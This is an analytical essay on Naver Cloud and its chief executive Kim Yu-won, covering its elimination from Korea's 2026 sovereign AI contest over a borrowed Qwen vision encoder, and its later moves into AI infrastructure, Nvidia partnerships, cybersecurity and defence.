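DigitalToday gives the fullest account of the scoring. Benchmarks counted for 40 of the 100 points: 10 for a government agency's tests, 20 for thirteen internationally known benchmarks, and 10 for tests against a leading foreign model that each team chose. Ten outside experts awarded another 35 points after reading the technical reports and training logs. The last 25 came from 49 professional users, including founders of AI startups, who tried websites built on the models and judged their usefulness and running cost.

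The experts considered independence in their scoring, and the ministry then also used it as a condition that could eliminate a team regardless of its total score. At the January briefing, a reporter asked whether this cutoff had existed from the start. In the transcript in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project as Naver Cloud Fails* (2026), the vice minister described the project's aims but did not answer yes or no.

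### SEED 8B Omni and SEED 32B Think

Naver Cloud released two models for the contest on 29 December 2025. The announcement mentions Kim only as chief executive and quotes only Sung Nako (Naver, 2025).

HyperCLOVA X SEED 8B Omni, which has about 8 billion parameters, can take in and produce text, images and sound. It treats images and speech as extra vocabulary. One component turns an image into a 27 by 27 grid of tokens, and another turns speech into 25 tokens a second. The language model predicts these tokens the same way it predicts words, and decoders convert them back into images or sound.

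Naver said in its announcement that the model learned text, images and audio together "from the outset". However, *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026), the HyperCLOVA X team's technical report, states that the team first trained the model on text alone, then added the image and audio tokens while keeping the text parts fixed, and only afterwards trained everything together.

Like the earlier models, 8B Omni compared better with its rivals in Korean than in English. It scored 64.9 on a set of Korean professional exams, against 31.1 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni, which is about the same size. Its lead was smaller on a general English test, 75.7 to 71.6, and it lost on a test of English video, 58.2 to 64.3. Thirty listeners rated its Korean speech about equal to that of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and its English speech the lowest of the five systems they heard.

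SEED 32B Think is larger and more conventional. It reasons step by step about text and images and answers in text. For spoken conversation, Naver added one module that converts speech into text and another that reads the answer aloud, according to Naver's *HyperCLOVA X OMNI* (2026). Naver tested it on photographs of the 2026 university entrance exam, and it got full marks in English and Korean history. In December Naver claimed the top grade in "all major subjects", but by January it was claiming this for "most subjects".

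### How the encoder gave itself away

The encoder in 32B Think turns images into numbers for the language model. It cuts the image into squares of 14 by 14 pixels and computes a list of numbers for each part of the picture, representing, for example, that it contains an edge, a letter or a face. A small adapter then converts these lists to the length that the language model uses for words, and the model processes them along with the text. The encoder is a neural network that learned to recognize such features from a great many images.

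Early in January, developers compared the weights of Naver's encoder with those of an encoder from Alibaba's Qwen family. Newsspace (2026) reports a cosine similarity of 99.51% and a Pearson correlation of at least 98.98%. Cosine similarity is computed from the two lists of weights by multiplying the numbers in the same position, adding the products, and dividing the sum by each list's length (the square root of its sum of squares). The result is 1 if the lists are identical or proportional, and about 0 if they are unrelated. The Pearson correlation is the same calculation after subtracting each list's average.

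If two teams trained the same design separately, the score would be near zero, because each network starts from different random numbers and ends up storing what it learns in different places. A score of 99.5% is overwhelming evidence that one encoder started as a copy of the other. Naver Cloud did not dispute this, and on 6 January it acknowledged that it had "strategically adopted a proven external encoder".

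The HyperCLOVA X team's *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026) and the report on 8B Omni both name Qwen2.5-VL as the source. Many other reports incorrectly give it as "Qwen 2.4".

Accounts also differ on whether Naver borrowed an audio encoder. It did so for 8B Omni, whose report describes a pretrained audio encoder and credits it to the paper on Qwen2-Audio, another Alibaba model. Alibaba had in turn started from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. The architecture in the 32B Think report has no audio encoder, which is consistent with that model receiving speech only after a separate module has turned it into text.

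The reports describe other foreign components that attracted much less attention. 8B Omni turns images into tokens using a frozen copy of a component based on Google's SigLIP 2. For 32B Think, the team fine-tuned a small Qwen model to grade Korean documents before training, and modified an existing open-source tokenizer instead of building a new one. None of this makes the language model foreign, but it shows how hard it would be to find a model with no outside work in it.

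### The decision of 15 January

On 15 January 2026 the ministry eliminated two teams, NC AI and Naver Cloud, instead of one. NC AI had the lowest score. Naver Cloud was among the top four and would have advanced on points, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver's Unexpected Exit in First Evaluation* (2026), but the ministry ruled that its model was not independent. LG came first with 90.2 points, against an average of 79.7 for the five teams. The ministry did not publish Naver Cloud's scores.

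The ministry explained independence in technical, policy and ethical terms. Technically, a team could use open-source designs but had to initialise the weights, discarding any trained values, and train the model itself. On policy, Korea had to be able to develop and operate the model in any situation, without outside control. Ethically, teams had to obey licences and disclose what they had drawn on.

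Naver Cloud was eliminated because it failed the technical condition. In an exchange published in DigitalToday's *government to add one elite team in homegrown foundation model project*, second vice minister Ryu Je-myung said there were "no licensing issues" with its encoders, but that using the weights as they were was a problem. He wanted Korean companies to gain experience building a model from the start. In Bizhankook's *'White Apron' Naver Eliminated*, he compared using existing weights to "free-riding" on somebody else's training. Evaluators had also criticised Upstage and SK Telecom over how they credited earlier work, but the ministry treated this as an ethical shortcoming that did not warrant elimination.

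Ryu was partly wrong when he told the briefing that Naver had used the encoder weights "in a frozen state", without updating them. This is true of the audio encoder in 8B Omni, but according to the report on 32B Think, the team kept training the vision encoder throughout so that it would learn Korean landmarks, cultural objects and dense Korean print. This training explains why the similarity was 99.5% and not 100%. The correction would not have changed the result for Naver Cloud, because further training of somebody else's weights is still not training from scratch, but it does make "free-riding" too harsh a description of how Naver used the vision encoder.

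Naver Cloud said that it respected the judgment and was "not reviewing" a second attempt, according to DigitalToday, although the ministry had opened the vacant place to eliminated teams. NC AI and Kakao also declined. People in the industry told The Financial News (*Backlash after 'Team Korea AI' loses in first round*, 2026) that a newcomer would have to catch up with three teams already at work, and that a company that had just lost had little incentive to try again. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud consortium to develop sovereign AI model for cybersecurity* (2026) reports that a consortium led by Naver Cloud won a separate government project, for a cybersecurity model, in September 2026.

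### Naver's defence

Naver Cloud argued that the encoder was a standard part. It called the choice "a high-level engineering decision" that made the whole system more stable, and compared the encoder to an optic nerve, which carries signals to the brain but does not think. It said the parts that reason and judge were its own. The Asia Business Daily's *Controversy Over 'From Scratch' Standards for Proprietary AI Models* reports that a representative said Naver could switch to its own encoder later. The company also pointed to VUClip as an example of its own vision technology.

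The optic nerve is a poor comparison. As The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Shocked by Elimination from National AI Project* points out, an encoder does some of the interpreting, because it determines which features of an image reach the language model. The representative quoted on 6 January also counted encoders among the things that "do not require retraining", whereas Naver's engineers wrote that training this one on Korean material was "essential". If the encoder matters that much to how well the model understands Korea, it is hard to describe it as a part that only passes data along.

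The claim that the encoder was a small part of the model is better supported. The same article in The Asia Business Daily gives its share as about 12% of the parameters, apparently at second hand. The true share may well be lower, because 12% of a model with 32 billion parameters would be nearly 4 billion, six times the size of the encoder that Naver later built itself.

Naver also told the ministry that it had its own encoder and that the borrowed one played a minor role. It sent this explanation after the evaluation had begun, and the ministry did not take it into account. Ryu said that Naver had not asked beforehand whether it could use the encoders. Even if the rules were unclear, Naver took a large and avoidable risk, since it had an alternative and knew the contest was about independence.

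Accounts differ on how unclear the criteria were. Kan and colleagues say the government decided only after the submissions that auxiliary parts also needed fresh weights. Ryu maintained that the guidelines contained relevant wording and examples, and that the ministry had explained the concept at information sessions. But he promised more detailed criteria for the second round, possibly with different scores for different degrees of in-house training, which suggests that the first criteria were open to dispute.

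### Kim's remark about KT, turned around

The press reports on the dispute quote Naver Cloud and unnamed representatives but not Kim, though The Asia Business Daily printed his photograph beside the company's defence. He may have responded elsewhere, but these arguments are the company's and cannot simply be attributed to him.

Kim's silence in the coverage is awkward because he had said of KT in April that it was absurd to import foreign technology and relabel it as sovereign. Nine months later his own company had put a Chinese encoder into its entry for a national contest in sovereign AI. Naver did not mention Qwen in its December announcement. It had also used the same contrast as Kim to promote an earlier model, SEED 14B Think. The Financial News' *Naver Cloud, Free Commercial Release of Inference Model* (2025) presents that model as built "from scratch", unlike modified foreign ones.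 Kim's standard in April had included domestically developed technology, and 32B Think did not meet that standard in how it handled images.

DigitalToday quotes Seong-yeop Lee, a professor of technology management at Korea University, who found the ministry's decision predictable. He said the government wanted AI for core national infrastructure, so the model must not carry a risk of technological dependence.

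But KT had planned to import a complete language model, GPT-4o, whereas Naver had itself trained the language model in 32B Think, using 6 trillion tokens in the first stage alone. Naver also had a copy of the encoder's weights, which it could run on its own machines, change or replace. Critics worried that Alibaba might alter its licence, but that would mainly affect future versions, and Alibaba could not disable the copy in Naver's data centre.

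Kyung-jeon Lee, who teaches big data applications at Kyung Hee University, told DigitalToday that "what matters is the rights relationship". He argued that if Korea can modify and operate a model independently, it need not insist on building it from scratch.

I'd be wrong to treat these professors as simply disagreeing about Naver.

They were judging it by different aims. One was to keep a model running whatever a foreign company or government does, which was Kim's main concern in April. 32B Think meets that aim, while KT's version of GPT-4o would not have. The other was for Korean engineers to learn how to build every important part, and a borrowed encoder fails to meet that aim however small it is. The contest was about both aims, and Kim had spoken in April in a way that invited people to judge Naver by both.

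Naver later showed that it could replace the part. In June 2026 it described HyperCLOVA X CLIP, a vision encoder with about 637 million parameters that it had trained from random weights on Korean and English material, and its own audio encoder. Naver's *Seeing and hearing the field for ourselves* (2026) says that SEED 4B, the model built on these encoders, beat 8B Omni on every benchmark in the comparison at half the size. SEED 4B had also had much more training in reasoning, so the improvement can't be attributed to the encoders alone.

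The company was now selling the model to the armed forces, and its argument had changed since January. It wrote that defence customers could adopt a model with confidence only if its maker had used its own technology "rather than borrowed from an outside source".

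## From model to infrastructure: Kim's statements in 2026

Kim met Korean reporters in Las Vegas on 19 May 2026 during Dell Technologies World, the computer maker Dell's conference, four months after Naver Cloud lost the government contest. He said competition in AI was moving from models to infrastructure. Jin-ho Lee (2026), reporting for DigitalToday, quotes Kim calling an AI cloud "close to a comprehensive art form" that combines models, hardware, operations and services.

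Kim had already described the model as one of six layers in his "AI value chain" a year earlier. But in 2023 he had sold HyperCLOVA X as a model for customers to adapt, and now it was one item in a package. A customer could rent whole GPU servers from Naver Cloud, or have it build a private AI cloud, even if the customer didn't want the company's model. Kim may well be right about the market, since anyone can download a good model for free but computing still costs money. He also had a motive for saying so, because Naver had just lost a contest about models and had 60,000 Nvidia processors on order.

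The Middle East came first among his markets. Naver had a joint venture there and wanted to go beyond maps and digital twins into data centres and cloud computing. Kim hoped the venture would grow into a region-wide company instead of one that "carries out projects". Southeast Asia had relatively good power supplies and strong demand for data centres, but local firms often could not build their own cloud software. He said European officials he had met wanted to control their data and infrastructure directly, without depending on the United States or China. Lee also lists Japan as a target. In August, Kim and Choi Soo-yeon joined President Lee Jae-myung's South American tour and met the Brazilian data-centre companies Scala and Tecto, according to Park Seo-rin's *Team Naver meets executives of Brazil's SDC and TDC* (2026).

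Naver Cloud's domestic business was changing in the same direction. In July, Jang Yu-mi of the technology news site ZDNet Korea judged that the company's recent projects put more weight on all the infrastructure for running AI than on supplying its own language model. For example, it planned a private cloud with the shipbuilder HD Korea Shipbuilding & Offshore Engineering to process design and production data. A Naver Cloud representative told Jang that the manufacturing deals were still memoranda that the company was trying to turn into business.

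### Benchmarks and the cost of a solved task

Kim told reporters to expect "a balanced AI model that considers both performance and efficiency" in the second half of 2026, along with new models for images and sound. Naver Cloud would train them on a cluster of 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs that it had been running since the start of the year.

On 30 October ZDNet Korea reviewed Naver's model development and named no new general model. Its main example was a version of HyperCLOVA X that Naver had tuned for its AI search service, AI Tab, and released in June, before Kim's period began. A Naver representative said the company was still improving HyperCLOVA X and increasing its parameter count. The review gave no scores that could be compared with those of OpenAI, Google or LG. Kim's deadline was still two months away.

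He had played down such scores in May, saying, "Comparing simply by benchmark figures is not always the best approach." He said the important thing was to find the best match of performance and cost in models that customers could use to solve real problems.

A simple calculation with invented numbers supports him. Suppose a cheap model costs 10 won per task and gets 90% of tasks right, and a better one costs 50 won and gets 95% right. If an employee can fix a failure for 200 won, the average cost per task is 10 + 0.10 × 200 = 30 won with the cheap model and 50 + 0.05 × 200 = 60 won with the better one. If a failure costs 2,000 won, the averages are 210 and 150 won, so the better model costs less overall. The two break even when a failure costs 800 won. Real buyers face the same tradeoff, but a benchmark gives them only the success rate, measured on tasks other than their own.

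AI Tab is a reasonable example of Kim's approach. Naver adjusted the model's size and structure to make it answer faster and run more efficiently, and the service passed 10 million users. A model that had the highest exam scores but took three times as long to answer would probably have been worse for search.

Still, this view is convenient for a company whose models trail on general tests, and Naver had not held it consistently. In December it had advertised its model's marks in the university entrance exam. The calculation above also requires a success rate, which a customer can't measure for every model on the market. Most buyers use benchmarks to cut a long list to two or three candidates for a proper trial.

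Without them, buyers are left with claims like ZDNet Korea's in June that the latest HyperCLOVA X was understood to outperform Nvidia's model of the same size. The article gave no source, test or number. Kim could have supported his own case with figures for solved tasks and their cost, at the Bank of Korea for example, but Lee's account of the interview contains none. His remark is a good reason to publish more kinds of measurement, not fewer.

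### HyperCLOVA X and Nvidia's Nemotron

The chipmaker Nvidia also makes a family of open models called Nemotron, whose weights others can download. In March 2026 it founded the Nemotron Coalition to develop the next generation with other companies. Naver Cloud became the first Korean member on 4 June, when it joined alongside H Company, Nous Research and Prime Intellect. The four brought the membership to twelve, including Mistral and Perplexity. Members contribute data, training environments, evaluation methods and specialist knowledge. Nvidia trains the resulting models on its own cloud, and they are to form the basis of Nemotron 4.

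Sung Nako, who commented for Naver Cloud, said the company would combine world-class technology with its own strengths in particular fields. Membership alone does little to increase Naver's reliance on foreign technology; if anything, Naver is contributing Korean expertise to an American model.

But some people in the Korean industry were uneasy. Kim Mi-jeong (2026) quotes one of them anonymously in *Naver advances its AI with Nvidia technology*. This person pointed out that Naver was ultimately Nvidia's customer, said that its ability to build its own models could weaken if it handled the cooperation badly, and asked who would own the weights if Naver trained an Nvidia model further.

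In a press release about its data centres on 25 July, Naver (2026) wrote that it was using its own data and know-how to develop new HyperCLOVA X models "to be based on" Nvidia's open Nemotron 3 Ultra. Read literally, this means that future HyperCLOVA X models will start from an American company's weights. Those weights would be a far larger foreign component than the Chinese encoder that led to Naver losing its place in the government contest, and using them would be very close to the relabelling that Kim had called absurd in KT's case.

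The literal reading of the July release may be wrong, since ZDNet Korea's October review describes HyperCLOVA X as a model Naver built from scratch and continues to improve. Naver might be developing two lines under one name, or the release might overstate a plan to use Nvidia's methods and data. The release includes no statement from Kim, who would be the obvious person to clarify this.

Even on the literal reading, Naver would be better off than KT was with GPT-4o, because it could keep its own copy of Nemotron, as it did with the encoder. But it could no longer claim to have developed the technology, and its engineers would lose some of the practice they get from building a large model from scratch.

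### The $10 billion AI factory

Naver and Nvidia announced their largest project on 8 June at Naver's headquarters. They planned to build AI factories, their name for large data centres that train and run AI models, with an eventual capacity of one gigawatt. Lee Hae-jin, Naver's founder and chairman, and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, spoke for the companies. Lee said Naver was "already prepared", and Huang said he had chosen it for its cloud technology. According to ZDNet Korea, the companies planned to start with 55 megawatts at Naver's Sejong data centre in the first half of 2027, then reach 100 megawatts later that year and 200 in 2028.

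The July release included a funding plan for the 200 megawatts. Brookfield, a Canadian investment company, would provide up to $9 billion, Nvidia would invest $1 billion, and Naver would fund the rest of the $10 billion, which would be nothing if Brookfield provided the full amount. Lee described Naver's deal with Brookfield as an "infrastructure supply agreement", which sounds more like a way to obtain equipment than a shareholding, but the release does not make clear who will own the machines.

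Naver calls this "sovereign AI factory infrastructure". Korean staff would run it in Korea, but an American company would supply the chips and the design, and a Canadian company would provide most of the money. The intended customers include American AI companies. In November 2025 Kim told reporters that the whole world was trying to reduce its dependence on Nvidia. Within nine months Nvidia had become an investor in Naver and a partner in model development, as well as its chip supplier.

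The commercial risk is at least as large. The $10 billion project costs more than Naver's total revenue in 2025, which was 12.04 trillion won, or $8.18 billion by the company's own conversion. The enterprise division, which sells AI, cloud services and digital twins, had revenue of 153.7 billion won in the second quarter of 2026, as Han Jeong-ho reports in *Naver's enterprise revenue up 21% in second quarter* (2026). That is about $104 million at Naver's exchange rate. The division was growing by 21% a year, but at its second-quarter rate it would take about 24 years to bring in $10 billion.

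At the August results presentation, Naver's finance chief, Kim Hee-cheol, answered doubts about demand. In Park Seo-rin's *Naver CFO sees no problem with AI factory supply and demand* (2026), he says that Naver can use some of the capacity itself. This would keep the machines running, but Naver's own services wouldn't bring in new revenue by using them.

The best evidence for Kim Yu-won's claim that infrastructure takes special skill comes from a colleague, Kim Byung-jun. He explained on 5 November that when thousands of GPUs start a job at once, they can briefly draw one and a half to two times their specified power, so an operator has to know how they behave in practice. Han Jeong-ho's interview with him, *Naver Cloud aims to be Asia's leading AI factory company* (2026), also shows how far Naver has to go. It has run GPUs since 2016, but its largest single cluster has had about 4,000, and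 he expects AI factories to need thousands to tens of thousands at once. He mainly wanted private customers around the world, and he hoped to make Naver Cloud the Asian equivalent of CoreWeave, a US company that rents out GPUs on a very large scale.

### A French model for Korean factories

Naver Cloud also sells access to other companies' AI. In an undated announcement, the French AI company Mistral describes a partnership to bring its manufacturing AI to Korean factories through Naver Cloud's platform. Mistral gives spotting quality defects in real time and choosing components as example uses, and says manufacturers could use the AI "without exporting their data".

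Kim could present this as independence from both the United States and China, which European officials had told him they wanted. But KT had made much the same argument for its work with Microsoft, and Kim had not accepted it. His objection may also apply to Naver, depending on who holds the model weights, which is unclear from Mistral's announcement.

### Security and defence

Of Kim's remarks in 2026, those on cybersecurity were the most like what he had said in 2025. On 3 September the government chose a consortium led by Naver Cloud to develop AI models for cybersecurity. Kim said he felt a responsibility to create AI that protects critical national infrastructure "with our technology".

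The consortium has 33 members and is developing two models in parallel. HyperCLOVA X will specialise in defence and EXAONE, from LG AI Research, in attack, because defenders need to understand how attackers move. The target is a mixture-of-experts model with 700 billion parameters, which uses only some of them for each token and so needs less computation than its size suggests. The members have about 830 terabytes of real training data from power companies, financial institutions, telecommunications firms and other sources, and will test the resulting models in seven sectors. They also plan to publish the models for commercial use.

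Both base models are Korean, so "our technology" fairly describes the software, but only in the national sense, because one of the models comes from LG, which had finished first when the ministry eliminated Naver. The processors are all Nvidia's. Naver Cloud contributes 4,000 B200s, LG contributes 256 of the older H200s, and the government contributes 256 B200s, less than 6% of the total. Naver Cloud had already begun pre-training on its own machines before the project formally started. These appear to be the cluster Kim had mentioned in May, so the security model and the "balanced" one either share a base or compete for processors.

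Two weeks later Kim gave a keynote at Cyber Summit Korea, which the National Intelligence Service and the National Security Research Institute organised in Seoul. He said Naver Cloud had more than 100 security staff and spent over 40 billion won a year on security, and would spend more. *Naver Cloud invests 40 billion won a year in security* (Bang Eun-ju, 2026) reports that most of the speech was about international cooperation. Kim argued that no company or country could deal with attackers alone, because they were using AI and sharing new methods across borders. He cited NATO's Locked Shields exercise and the hacker conference DEF CON, and said that Naver Cloud had competed in an AI hacking contest as part of a multinational team.

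Kim also said the security model was more than a product and called it "infrastructure" for national competitiveness. This is compatible with his plea for cooperation, because a country can share what it knows about attacks and still want its own model for power stations kept off the internet, where a foreign company's online service wouldn't work. The spending figures are weaker support because they measure how much Naver Cloud spends on security, not how many attacks it stops.

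Defence had become another priority. By June Naver Cloud had set up a defence AI unit that reported directly to Kim, according to Yu Seon-hui's *Naver Cloud, with a defence task force, unveils its battlefield AI strategy* (2026). In a short welcome at a seminar for military officials on 18 September, Kim said he hoped that what Naver built for Korea's forces would spread around the world. His colleague Yu Kyung-bum went further, saying that sovereign AI in defence was "not a choice but a condition of survival".

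Yu also explained how the armed forces could use a commercial model without giving away secrets. According to Choi Hyo-kyung's *Why is Naver in defence?* (2026), Naver Cloud would first train a "half-finished" model on public and unclassified military data. Its engineers would then take the model and their tools inside the closed military network and complete the training there with classified data. This plan applies Kim's 2023 offer, a general model that customers finish with their own data, to the military.

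### Sovereignty as the power to decide

On 6 October, Naver Cloud executive Bae Sung-jun told a forum in Seoul that sovereignty in computing was essentially the right to make decisions and did not require ownership. Most of the year's deals would be acceptable under this definition. iNews24 reports that he defined sovereign AI as the ability to build, run and change the whole stack according to domestic decisions.

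Bae divided the stack into chips and power, data centres, cloud, and models and services. He argued that practically no country could supply all of these by itself. Korea depended on Nvidia for chips, and the spread of good open-weight models had made it easier to use foreign ones. But Korea had to keep the authority to decide where data is stored, which security rules apply, and who may change a service's price, functions or operation. He considered the cloud the critical layer, because a country can buy chips and models quickly but needs years to learn how to run a cloud for many customers at once.

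Bae's definition is more realistic than Kim's of April 2025, which called for home-grown technology, a standard Naver itself could not meet. Its weakness is that a right to decide means little without alternatives. Korea may decide to expand its data centres, but the decision has no effect if Nvidia cannot deliver the chips. An open model is safer because the user keeps the copy.

The definition also places the indispensable skill in the cloud layer, where Naver Cloud makes its money. Bae went on to ask the government to buy more from Korean cloud companies, through subscriptions and multi-year contracts. He cited figures to show that the state was moving slowly. It aims to move all public information systems to the cloud by 2030 but had reached 42.4%, and the interior ministry's budget for the move had fallen from 178.6 billion won in 2022 to 65.2 billion. These figures support his complaint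 about public spending, but not his choice of the cloud as the layer that matters most.

Kim Yu-won also warned against entrusting national AI to "neoclouds", companies that buy GPUs in bulk and rent them out, because debt and reliance on a few customers make them fragile. A month later, Kim Byung-jun cited the neocloud CoreWeave as the model for Naver's ambitions in Asia. He argued that Naver differs from other neoclouds because it designs its own data centres and runs its own cloud services. Naver does both, but a $10 billion project exposes it to some of the same risks.

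Kim Yu-won has come close to Bae's position without clearly adopting it. On 3 November, while still chief executive, he told an army conference on modelling and simulation in Daejeon that the armed forces should keep control of their AI while quickly adopting proven private technology. Naver Cloud's account of the speech also includes a call for infrastructure by subscription, which Bae had made too. But control was already part of Kim's definition in 2025. Bae's new step was to accept foreign models, and Kim was recommending Korean private technology to the Korean army, so the speech doesn't show whether he accepts them too.
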